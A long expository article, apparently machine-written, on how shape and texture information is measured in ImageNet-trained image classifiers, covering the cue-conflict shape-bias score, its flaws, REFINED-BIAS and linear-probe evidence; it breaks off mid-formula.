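# Shape information in image classifiers and shape bias in their decisions

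## Image classifiers, object shape and texture

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and nobody specifies which properties of the image they should use. A photograph of an elephant contains the animal's outline, its wrinkled grey skin and usually some savannah, and any of these might be enough to get the label right. People mostly name objects by their shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that standard networks mostly follow texture (surface pattern, such as fur or skin) when shape and texture point to different objects. Researchers now summarise this tendency in a score called the shape bias, which is based on the labels a network gives to images with conflicting shape and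 texture. The score doesn't measure whether the network carries information about shape, or whether it needs that information to classify ordinary photographs.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes these grids through a stack of layers (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Each unit in a convolutional layer takes a small patch of the layer below, multiplies every number in the patch by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the sum. A set of weights is called a filter, and the network applies the same filter at every position. A filter that responds to vertical edges therefore produces a map of where the vertical edges are. Each layer has many filters, each of which produces its own map, and the numbers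 in those maps are the layer's activations.

Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the feature maps. A typical pooling unit keeps only the largest activation in a small neighbourhood. Its output therefore hardly changes when an edge moves by a pixel or two, but it loses some detail about exactly where the edge was.

A unit in the first layer depends on a few pixels. A unit higher up depends on a patch of units that each have a patch of their own, so the region of the image that can affect it grows with depth. That region is the unit's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a simple stack of layers. If layer i has filters kᵢ wide and moves them in steps of sᵢ, the width r for a unit at the top is

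r = 1 + Σᵢ (kᵢ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sᵢ₋₁

If a network applies a filter 3 pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time, then pools over 2 positions in steps of 2, then applies another filter of width 3, each resulting unit has a receptive field 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels wide. The three networks that matter most for this subject, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, have receptive fields 195, 212 and 483 pixels wide at their last convolutional stage, and the usual input image is 224 pixels wide. An object's whole outline can thus affect a single unit near the top of ResNet-50, but it may not do so to any useful degree. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more paths to the unit and affect it more, and training may leave the long-range connections with very little effect.

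The last layers of the network turn its maps into a label. ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions. It averages each map into one number, which discards where in the image the activation occurred, and a final linear layer then computes a score for every class as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages. AlexNet and VGG have several fully connected layers at this point, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The label is the class with the highest score. For a photograph of a Samoyed dog, LeCun and colleagues show a network with a score of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon and 2.7 for Pomeranian.

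Training sets the network's weights. It repeatedly compares the network's scores with the correct label, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that nothing in this procedure favours one kind of visual information over another. If fur is enough to identify a dog, the network can learn to identify dogs by fur alone.

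### ImageNet and the networks trained on it

Most of the work on shape and texture concerns networks trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Roughly 40% of the classes are animals and 50% are manufactured objects. The animals include many dog breeds, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) suggest in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a network would need texture to separate breeds of similar build.

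AlexNet, with eight layers, almost halved the error rate of its best competitors in the 2012 ImageNet competition and started the field's turn to deep networks. VGG, from 2014, is deeper and more uniform, with versions of 16 and 19 layers. ResNet-50, from 2015, has 50 layers arranged in blocks that each add their result to their input. Vision transformers, which arrived in 2020, cut the image into patches and use attention in place of convolution, so every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer. The founding experiments on shape and texture, between 2016 and 2022, mostly used AlexNet, VGG and ResNet-50. None of these three is close to the state of the art any more, so their results are mainly of historical interest, though they still shape the debate.

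### The shape hypothesis and the cue-conflict experiment

Before 2018, the usual account of image classifiers was that early layers detect edges, the next layers combine edges into small motifs, later layers assemble motifs into parts such as wheels or ears, and the last layers detect objects as combinations of parts. LeCun and colleagues described this hierarchy in 2015. The same year, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that "the network acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category". Geirhos and colleagues named this view the shape hypothesis.

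Some evidence supported the view that image classifiers recognise objects by shape. Visualisations of what drives a unit often showed object parts in the higher layers. In 2016 Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck found that networks could name about 40% of plain black silhouettes, which would be hard to do without any shape information. Other evidence pointed to texture. Networks still recognised images after researchers had scrambled them into texture, and they did badly on sketches, which keep shape and drop texture. Gatys and colleagues had also shown in 2015 that a linear classifier could classify images from a summary of a network's texture statistics with hardly any loss of accuracy.

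Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on images with the texture removed. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. But networks do badly on almost any image that looks unlike their training data, so their failure on edge drawings might be due more to the strangeness of the drawings than to difficulty with shape. The group therefore wanted an image with roughly natural statistics in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

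They built these images from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes, and 48 photographs of textures, three per class. Five of the classes were animals (elephant, bear, dog, cat and bird), five were vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six were everyday objects (knife, bottle, oven, chair, keyboard and clock). For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was many copies side by side, such as a group of bottles, because they defined texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, not just its silhouette. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

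A technique called style transfer merged one object photograph with one texture photograph to make each image. It adjusts an image's pixels until the activations in a trained network roughly match those for the object photograph, which preserves the layout. At the same time, it roughly matches the correlations between feature maps to those for the texture photograph, calculating them over the whole image without regard to position. Five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories gave 1,280 images. The bias analysis excluded the 80 with matching shape and texture, leaving 1,200 cue-conflict images.

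Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second (the paper gives 300 milliseconds in one place and 200 in another), followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short any further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the group mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories. Among the responses that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

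| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The shape column gives the shape bias, and a network below 50% counts as texture-biased. GoogLeNet is another convolutional network of the period. The gap between people and networks is large enough to remain despite doubts about individual figures. For example, the same group later obtained 25.3% for a different software version of AlexNet. In a separate run, people told to ignore shape and click on the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. The contrast was weaker in a control experiment that filled object silhouettes with conflicting textures, where the networks' texture bias was less pronounced.

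Networks of the same design can favour shape when they are trained differently. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly selected painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. Hermann and colleagues later trained a ResNet-50 to a shape bias of 62.2% without paintings, using colour distortion, blur, noise, gentler cropping and longer training, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

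The test is still in use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) mostly discuss its faults in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, but they call it the de facto standard for measuring such biases. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) applies a version of it to a smaller dataset related to ImageNet and again finds that standard networks mostly follow texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shift towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) treats the score as a useful but incomplete measure of how a network represents shape.

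### Four questions about one knife

Hermann and colleagues illustrate the cue-conflict images with a knife that has an elephant's texture. A typical ImageNet network labels it "elephant". The image raises at least four questions about shape, and the label answers only one.

A classifier's preference is the cue it follows when an image's shape and texture conflict. In this example it follows texture. Shape bias measures how often the classifier follows shape across the whole set of such images.

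If a network labels a knife with elephant skin "elephant", it still has information about the shape if "knife" can be recovered from its activations. The label can't settle this because it shows only the class with the highest score. If the evidence for "elephant" adds up to 5 and the evidence for "knife" to 4, the label is "elephant", just as it would be if the evidence for "knife" were zero. The probabilities of the other classes don't help much either. When Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 an image of a cat with elephant skin, its top three classes were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%), which left practically no probability for any kind of cat. But these probabilities come from the network's final output, and earlier layers may still distinguish a cat with elephant skin from a knife with elephant skin.

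Reliance is how much accuracy a network loses when an experimenter removes shape or texture from ordinary photographs, for example by scrambling the outline or smoothing away the texture. In these photographs, both cues belong to the same object. A network's preference for one cue over the other is a poor guide to its reliance on either. It could classify by elephant skin texture whenever that is present and still need the outline to recognise real knives, since polished steel looks much the same on a knife as on a ladle.

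When a network labels an image "knife", or when "knife" can be recovered from its activations, the basis may be local or global shape. Local shape consists of contour features, such as a sharp point and a long straight edge, wherever they are in the image. Global shape is the arrangement of the whole, in this case one blade and one handle joined end to end in the right proportions. Cutting up the outline and rearranging the pieces would destroy this arrangement but leave most of the point and the edge intact. Baker and colleagues ran tests of this sort on silhouettes and concluded that the networks they tested had access to local shape only.

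A network's preference for shape or texture, the amount of shape information it carries, and the form of that information can occur in almost any combination. For example, a network can prefer texture and still carry plenty of information about shape, but only as fragments of contour. Researchers don't always distinguish these properties. Geirhos and colleagues measured the labels networks chose, but they conclude in their abstract that ImageNet training produces a "texture-based representation", which is a claim about the network's internals. Their experiment makes that claim plausible but doesn't establish it.

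### The latency problem

Baker and colleagues called this gap the latency problem. Shape and texture usually go together in natural images, so experimenters have to separate them to test the role of each. If a network then fails because the usual texture is missing or misleading, shape does not dominate its decisions, but the network may still have captured it. The shape information may be latent, with other cues weighing more in the final scores. For example, a network shown the elephant-textured knife may represent the blade's shape well but give more weight to the skin.

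To keep texture from overshadowing shape, Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on images with little texture, namely glass figurines, outline drawings and black silhouettes. If a network classifies such images correctly, some property of the contours must have affected its output. Failure is harder to interpret, because glass has a distinctive surface and very little in ImageNet resembles an outline drawing. Baker and colleagues concede that a network that fails on outlines may still use some shape information in more natural images. They also warn against concluding too readily that networks use shape, since earlier studies that drew this conclusion had not separated local features from global form.

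### Linear probes

The other way round the problem is to ignore the network's own labels and examine its activations directly. The standard instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed as a general tool. For the shape of cue-conflict images it works like this:

1. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that none of its weights can change.
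2. Run the images through it and record the activations at one layer. Each image becomes a long list of numbers.
3. Attach to each list the label of interest, here the shape. The elephant-textured knife gets the label "knife".
4. Train a new linear classifier to predict that label from the list. It computes one weighted sum per class, exactly as a network's own final layer does.
5. Test the classifier on images that it did not train on, and compare its accuracy with chance, which is one in 16, or 6.25%.

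The probe is softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at a layer and W and b are the probe's own weights. Training changes only W and b. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without affecting what they measure. A probe's accuracy measures how much information about some factor can be extracted from that layer with weighted sums of its activations.

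The restriction to weighted sums is essential because no layer can contain more information about an image than the pixels do. If any method of extraction were allowed, no layer would be a better source of shape information than the raw photograph. A network rearranges information into a more usable form, and a linear probe measures how far the rearrangement has gone. When Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the ordinary ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50, the probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, then fell almost continuously to 31% after the last.

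Hermann and colleagues used the same method to study shape. They trained probes on frozen AlexNet and ResNet-50 models. The models labelled most cue-conflict images by texture, but the probes identified the objects' shapes at many times the chance rate.

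## What the shape-bias score counts

A classifier can do three things with a cue-conflict image. It can name the object that supplied the shape, name the object that supplied the texture, or name something else. If S is the percentage of images that it labels by shape (the shape match) and T the percentage that it labels by texture (the texture match), then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Images that get some third label don't appear in the formula at all.

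Hermann and colleagues publish S and T next to the ratio. Their standard ResNet-50 had a shape match of 11.7% and a texture match of 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. Over 1,200 images, that is about 140 labelled by shape, 580 by texture and 480 by neither. The elephant-textured knife counts as neither if the network calls it a bottle. The 19.5% is the share of shape labels among the roughly 720 images labelled by shape or texture. Across all 1,200 images, the network named the shape in fewer than one in eight.

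The score depends only on how large S is relative to T. A network that labels half the images by shape and half by texture scores 50%, and so does one that labels 2% by shape, 2% by texture and the other 96% as something unrelated. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* calls the metric "inherently relative". It goes up when a network gets better at shape or worse at texture.

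Papers also differ in how they average. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies the same formula to each object category separately and reports the median. This gives a category in which the network recognises hardly anything as much weight as one in which it recognises nearly everything, so the result can differ from a score computed over all images at once.

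### A higher score without more shape

Hermann and colleagues compared networks trained with different objectives. Supervised networks learned from ImageNet's labels. Other networks learned without object labels, by predicting whether a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A third objective, called exemplar, trained networks to produce similar activations for differently cropped and altered copies of the same photograph. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to name the ImageNet classes, so that they could give every network the cue-conflict test.

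| Network and objective | Shape match | Texture match | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| AlexNet, supervised | 17.5% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 29.8% | 57.0% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 12.6% | 29.5% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 37.2% |

The rotation-trained ResNet-50 scores about ten points higher than the supervised one. Its shape match is 0.7 points higher, or about eight images out of 1,200, while its texture match is 18.4 points lower, or about 220 images. The change in shape match alone would have raised the score from 21.9% to 22.8%, and the change in texture match alone would have raised it to 31.2%. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from lost texture recognition, and the images that the network no longer labels by texture mostly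 get a label that matches neither their shape nor their texture.

Hermann and colleagues suggest a reason: a texture that looks the same whichever way up it is can't help a network work out how far a photograph has been turned. That would explain why the rotation network is weak on texture. It would be right to say that this network is less texture-biased, but wrong to infer that it has learned more about shape. (The same objective did more for AlexNet, where shape match rose from 17.5% to 21.6%. Even there, most of the jump in the score, from 29.8% to 47.0%, came from texture.)

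The two AlexNet rows show the opposite problem. The exemplar network makes more than a quarter fewer shape matches and more than a quarter fewer texture matches than the other network, yet their scores are almost the same.

A higher score can also mean that a network names more shapes. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues trained to a shape bias of 62.2% had a shape match of 38.3%, compared with the standard network's 11.7%, and a texture match of 23.3%, compared with 48.4%. The share of images with neither label hardly changed. But readers can't distinguish this improvement from the rotation network's if a paper reports only the ratio.

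### A classifier with two signals

Even when S and T are both known, the cue-conflict test doesn't show what shape information a network has or what information it needs. Suppose, for example, that a classifier distinguishes knives from elephants using two numbers computed from each image. The shape signal s is +1 for a knife's outline and −1 for an elephant's. The texture signal t is +3 for steel and −3 for elephant skin. The classifier outputs "knife" if s + t is positive and "elephant" if it is negative.

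In ordinary photographs the two signals agree, so the sum is +4 or −4 and the classifier is always right. The elephant-textured knife gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier answers "elephant". A steel-textured elephant gives −1 + 3 = 2, so it answers "knife". The classifier follows texture whenever the two signals conflict, so its shape bias is 0%.

The activations still contain the shape, and a linear probe with a weight of 1 on s and 0 on t recovers it without error. The classifier can also recognise ordinary photographs from either cue alone, with no loss of accuracy. If an experimenter removes the texture, t becomes 0 and the sum is +1 or −1, which still has the right sign. If the experimenter removes the shape instead, the sum is +3 or −3, which also has the right sign.

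Small changes to the classifier or to its photographs alter the information and the reliance while leaving the shape bias at zero:

| Classifier | Shape bias | Can a probe read the shape? | Accuracy without shape | Accuracy without texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by s + t | 0% | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Decides by s + t, but a tenth of ordinary photographs have no usable texture (t = 0) | 0% | Yes | 95% | 100% |
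| Computes s but decides by t alone | 0% | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| Never computes s | 0% | No | 100% | 50% |

(The probe here sees all four combinations of shape and texture. If it saw only conflicts between two classes, it could cheat by reading the texture and answering the opposite.)

The row with the missing textures is the hardest to reconcile with reading shape bias as a measure of reliance. In a tenth of that row's photographs, the classifier has only the outline to go on. Without shape, it must guess on those photographs and gets half of them wrong, whereas removing texture does not lower its accuracy. Judged by how much accuracy falls when each cue is removed, the classifier relies more on shape than on texture, although it follows texture in every conflict.

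The toy has two signals and real networks have thousands, so it shows only that these combinations are possible. Two findings give some reason to think they are plausible in real networks. Hermann and colleagues' probes recovered object shape from networks with low scores. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a counterpart to the toy's loud texture signal. Its experiments used pairs of features and separately varied their predictive value and their availability (roughly, how easily a network can pick a feature up). When both features predicted the class equally well, networks relied more on the more available one. When its advantage in availability was large enough, they did so even if it predicted the class less well. A network could thus follow texture because texture is easy to pick up, while shape remains just as informative.

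Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between preference and reliance in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Like Burgert and colleagues, they suppress one cue at a time, but they reach the opposite conclusion about which cue convolutional networks rely on more.

### The case for the score

A network's preference for shape or texture is still worth measuring, and the cue-conflict test measures it fairly directly. If a network classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, texture outweighed shape in that decision, whatever else the network computed. The test requires no access to the network's activations and no further training, and it produces a single score in minutes.

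The score is also measured the same way for people and networks, with the same images and the same 16 possible answers. Geirhos and colleagues used only photographs that their networks classified correctly, so when a network doesn't go by shape, the reason can't be that it was unable to recognise the object in the original photograph. When they told people to ignore texture, the responses were almost exactly the same as under neutral instructions, which suggests that people go by shape unprompted.

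Leaving out the third kind of label has a purpose too. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. If they had reported shape match alone, a poor classifier would look biased against shape when it actually recognised very little. Dividing by S + T restricts the comparison to images in which the classifier recognised one of the two cues. However, the ratio then doesn't show how often the classifier recognised neither cue, which is the problem with the rotation network's score. The simplest remedy is to print S and T beside the ratio.

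### Faults in the images and in the choice of labels

This remedy assumes that each image contains one recognisable shape and one recognisable texture, which Kim and colleagues dispute in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Style transfer can carry over pieces of outline from the texture photograph, so that the supposed texture contains the shape of the object it came from. The risk is greatest for manufactured objects, whose "texture" was many small copies of the object. A network that labels a car covered in bottle fragments "bottle" counts as following texture, but it may have recognised the outline of a bottle.

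People also recognise the shape in cue-conflict images more easily than the texture. Kim and colleagues had 22 people label both, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed with each other more about shape. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.72 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

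When Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data from the run in which people tried to name the texture, they found that people succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, where chance is 6.25%. Shape surely influenced some of the wrong answers. But people had recognised almost all of the texture photographs before style transfer, so style transfer probably also made the textures harder to recognise. If people often can't tell what the texture is, T is low because they don't recognise it, as it was for the rotation network, and the human score of 95.9% overstates how strongly they prefer shape. The 14.2% and Kim and colleagues' 42% are both far too low for a fair test of that preference, though they aren't directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues' participants had seen examples of each class beforehand and had to name both cues.

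The strength of the texture also affects networks. Style transfer covers the whole image, including the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that every model's shape bias rose as the background texture was made fainter. A network's shape bias therefore depends on the images used to measure it. Scores from one image set can rank networks, but fainter textures would change which networks fall on each side of the 50% line between "texture-biased" and "shape-biased".

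Kim and colleagues' last objection is to the restricted list of possible answers. To score an ImageNet network, experimenters add up the probabilities of the classes that belong to each of the 16 categories, discard all other classes and take the highest total. Suppose an image combines the shape of a knife with the texture of an elephant, and a network gives most of its probability to "indri", a little to kinds of knife and less to kinds of elephant. The network's real answer is "indri", but the test records "knife", a shape match. Across 20 ImageNet networks, average shape accuracy was 4% when all labels counted and 20% over the restricted set. So in roughly four in five of the recorded shape matches, the network's first choice among all labels did not match the shape.

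Restricting the labels to the 16 categories also changes the ratio, and not always in the same direction. In Kim and colleagues' figures, AlexNet's shape bias is 20.0% over all labels and 26.4% over the 16 categories, while that of InceptionV3, a later convolutional network, is 55.8% over all labels and 50.4% over the 16. People in the experiment also had only 16 icons to click on, and some of them might have preferred another answer, so restricting the network too seems fairer when comparing it with people. The full list is better for describing what a network does when nobody narrows its options.

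### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, called REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. To make a shape image, they find the object's region in a photograph, blur its interior to suppress the texture, extract the contours and draw them in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its boundary, and shuffle them. People then removed failed images by hand, though the group reports that its conclusions hold without this step. In a study, 66 participants recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.79.

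The measure is also different. It is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r over all the images, where r is the correct label's rank when the network's scores put all the labels in order. A correct label in first place contributes 1, in second place 0.5 and in hundredth place 0.01. Near misses therefore add to the score, which they don't in shape match. Kim and colleagues compute this average separately for the shape images and the texture images and call the results shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity. They also define a preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

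They applied both tests to 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in training. Four of them show how far the tests can diverge:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Mixed augmentation | 20.5% | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet, then ImageNet alone | 22.9% | 0.680 | 0.537 |
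| Adversarial, among the strongest settings | 73.8% | 0.429 | 0.503 |

Mixed augmentation blends or masks training photographs and varies their appearance. The network trained this way is much better than the standard one at recognising both shape and texture, but its shape bias is slightly lower. Adversarial training uses images with small alterations computed to fool the network. At this setting it more than triples the shape bias, but the resulting network is worse than the standard one at recognising either cue. Someone who saw only the cue-conflict scores would wrongly conclude that this network had learned the most about shape.

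Damage to a network can have a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with fewer bits, from 32 down to 2, the cue-conflict shape bias rose, while ImageNet accuracy and the REFINED-BIAS sensitivities to shape and texture fell. Across the 32 versions of ResNet-50, higher ImageNet accuracy went with higher sensitivity to both cues, which fits the idea that good classifiers use whatever cues are available and don't have to give up one to gain the other.

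The separate sensitivities are an improvement because they would expose a case like the rotation network. The evidence that REFINED-BIAS is the more accurate test of bias is weaker. Kim and colleagues validate it against their expectations. For example, they expect training on stylised images to raise shape preference, but see no particular reason for adversarial training to do so. REFINED-BIAS results match these expectations, and cue-conflict results often don't. But the effect of adversarial training on shape preference is one of the things such a test should help establish. Some of the groups are also tiny. The stylised and contrastive groups have three networks each, so the lack of a significant change in their cue-conflict scores means little.

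Their choice of classes is more troubling. They picked ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognise mainly by surface, such as strawberry, cheetah and dishrag. There is a good argument for choosing new classes, because the original 16 categories came from work on degraded images and include boats and cars, whose metal surfaces identify almost nothing and so can't provide a fair test of texture. But the new preference measure compares how well a network recognises the outline of an hourglass with how well it recognises the surface of a strawberry. A standard ResNet-50 comes out almost exactly balanced, and a different selection of classes could have shifted the result in either direction.

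Kim and colleagues also ran the test on classes without a dominant cue. The four kinds of training that they expected to raise shape preference no longer had a significant effect, while adversarial training, which they expected to have no effect, now had a significant one. They conclude that a reliable measurement requires classes with a dominant cue. But the differences they found could equally be specific to such classes. Many ImageNet classes have no dominant cue, and how training affects shape preference on those remains an open question.

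Almost nothing in ImageNet looks like white contours on a black background, so these images also bring back the difficulty that led Geirhos and colleagues to build conflict images. Kim and colleagues reply that networks do much better on their images than on earlier ones of this kind, which reduces the problem. But a network trained with heavy augmentation may do well on line drawings partly because it copes better with strange images in general, not only because it has learned more about shape.

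Most importantly, REFINED-BIAS contains no images in which shape and texture conflict. It measures how well a network can use each cue when the other is absent, but a network that can use both may still rely heavily on one when they conflict. The toy classifier that decides by s + t would classify every shape image and every texture image correctly, giving it a preference of exactly 50%, yet it would choose the texture class on every cue-conflict image.

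## Decoding object shape from texture-biased networks

A linear probe can decode shape from the toy classifier's activations even though the classifier labels every conflicting image by texture. Hermann and colleagues looked for shape information in two real networks. An early version of their paper, *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann and Kornblith, 2019), compares a network that represents shape but classifies by texture to a fabric salesman who calls an armchair "velvet" while knowing that it's an armchair.

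### The experiment

The networks were an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with centre crops, which keep the middle of each photograph. Training usually uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of the picture and make networks more texture-biased, so these two are fairly mild cases of texture bias. The ResNet-50 labelled 15.7% of the cue-conflict images by shape and 44.9% by texture, a shape bias of 25.9%.

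Hermann and colleagues probed both networks with the 1,200 cue-conflict images. In AlexNet they used the last convolutional layer, including its max pooling, and the two fully connected layers after it. In ResNet-50 they used the last convolutional maps before and after the network averages them. For each layer they trained two probes by logistic regression, one for the image's shape and one for its texture. Chance was 6.25% for both. The accuracies are averages over five different divisions of the images into training and test sets:

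| Layer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer, before averaging | 66.2% | 80.9% |

(These are the best accuracies that the probes reached at any point in their training, which flatters them a little.)

Both shape probes did more than ten times as well as chance. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture throughout the convolutional layers, although the network favours texture when it classifies images.

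The two probes on a layer used the same test images, so their accuracies give a minimum for how often both were right. This minimum is 66.2 + 80.9 − 100 = 47.1% of the images for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. In a large share of the images, one layer therefore carries both the shape and the texture, while the network's label can name only one of them. The shape probes also succeeded on many images where style transfer had left the texture clear enough to decode.

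### The probes and the networks' own labels

AlexNet itself labelled only 19.3% of the images by shape. For both networks, the shape probe was right about four times as often as the network's own label. Some of this gap may come from the probe's advantages rather than from shape information that the network has but doesn't use. The probe was trained on hundreds of cue-conflict images, with labels that rewarded it for ignoring texture, and it only had to separate 16 classes, whereas the network learned 1,000 classes from ordinary photographs.

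The texture probe gives some idea of how much these advantages raise a probe's score. It reached 80.9% on ResNet-50, which itself labelled 44.9% of images by texture and is not thought to neglect texture. The probe's score was less than twice the network's for texture, but about four times the network's for shape (66.2% against 15.7%). The difference between these ratios is better evidence of underused shape information than the shape scores alone.

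Two other experiments removed some of the probe's advantages. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained probes on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where texture is still a useful cue, and tested them on cue-conflict images. Across several convolutional networks and transformers, the best intermediate layer outperformed the last layer by only about two percentage points on average. Even this is probably an overestimate, because they chose the best layer by its results on the test images. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs therefore benefits little from any additional shape information in the earlier layers.

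In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the averaged features that feed into the final layer of a standard ResNet-50 and retrained only that layer on Stylized ImageNet. The shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. When they added ordinary ImageNet photographs to the training data, the shape bias still rose to 30.6% and accuracy fell only to 74.5%.

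Some usable shape information therefore survives the averaging, and part of the texture bias comes from the weights that the final layer gives to the features. But a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet from the start has a shape bias of 81.4%, so new final weights cover only about a fifth of the distance. The rest seems to require different features. (These are ratios without shape and texture matches, so lost texture recognition could explain some of the rise, as it did for the rotation network.)

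### Repeated photographs in the test set

The 1,200 cue-conflict images use only 160 object photographs, so each photograph appears seven or eight times with different textures. A probe might learn to recognise a particular photograph of a knife without learning anything about knives in general. To guard against this, Hermann and colleagues held out one object photograph and one texture photograph per class in each split. On average, this left 716 images for training and 483 for testing.

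These numbers imply that the safeguard was only partial. If the training set leaves out every image made from a held-out object or texture photograph, it keeps 9/10 of the objects and 2/3 of the textures, or 60% of the images. That is 720 images, very close to the actual number, and it leaves 480 for the test set. Only 120 of those, a tenth of all images, contain a held-out object. In the other 360, three quarters of the test set, the object comes from a photograph that the shape probe was trained on in about five other textures. The texture probe had a harder test, since only one in six of its test images reused a texture photograph from training.

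A shape probe that recognised every repeated photograph and guessed on the new ones would score 75% plus a sixteenth of the remaining 25%, or 76.6%. AlexNet's 77.9% is barely above this and ResNet-50's 66.2% is below it. The same kind of texture probe would score only 22%. The texture results therefore show that the probes generalise to new photographs, while the shape results could in principle come almost entirely from repeated ones. AlexNet's apparent advantage for shape over texture may also be due to the shape test being easier.

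A real probe is unlikely to be perfect on old photographs and useless on new ones, so the correct reading is probably somewhere between the two extremes. Even on the pessimistic reading, the network contains some shape information. A probe can recognise the same knife under a new texture only if some activations depend on the object's layout and persist when the texture changes. This is weaker than the usual interpretation of the result, that the network represents what knives have in common.

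Another analysis in the paper avoids the repeated photographs. Hermann and colleagues classified each cue-conflict image by the five others with the most similar activations, excluding any that shared its object photograph or texture photograph. In a supervised ResNet-50 (a different version from the one they probed), the predicted class matched the texture for 62.7% of the images and the shape for 6.5%. In AlexNet, the figures were 14.0% and 11.6%.

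This similarity measure weights all activations equally, whereas a trained probe can rely on a few informative ones. The low score for ResNet-50 is therefore compatible with a successful shape probe, but it does suggest that the network's last layers represent shape weakly and texture strongly, much as the toy classifier does.

### Loss of shape information towards the output

In both networks, probes decode shape less accurately after the last convolutional layer. In AlexNet, shape accuracy falls through the fully connected layers, while texture becomes easier to decode. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy falls when the network averages its feature maps. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the classification layers remove shape information.

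In ResNet-50, the averaging itself could account for the fall. Before it, the network has 2,048 maps with 49 positions each, or 100,352 activations, and a probe can give each of them its own weight. If h(c, p) is the activation of map c at position p, the probe computes

Σ w(c, p) · h(c, p), summed over all maps and positions.

Afterwards, it has only the 2,048 averages and computes

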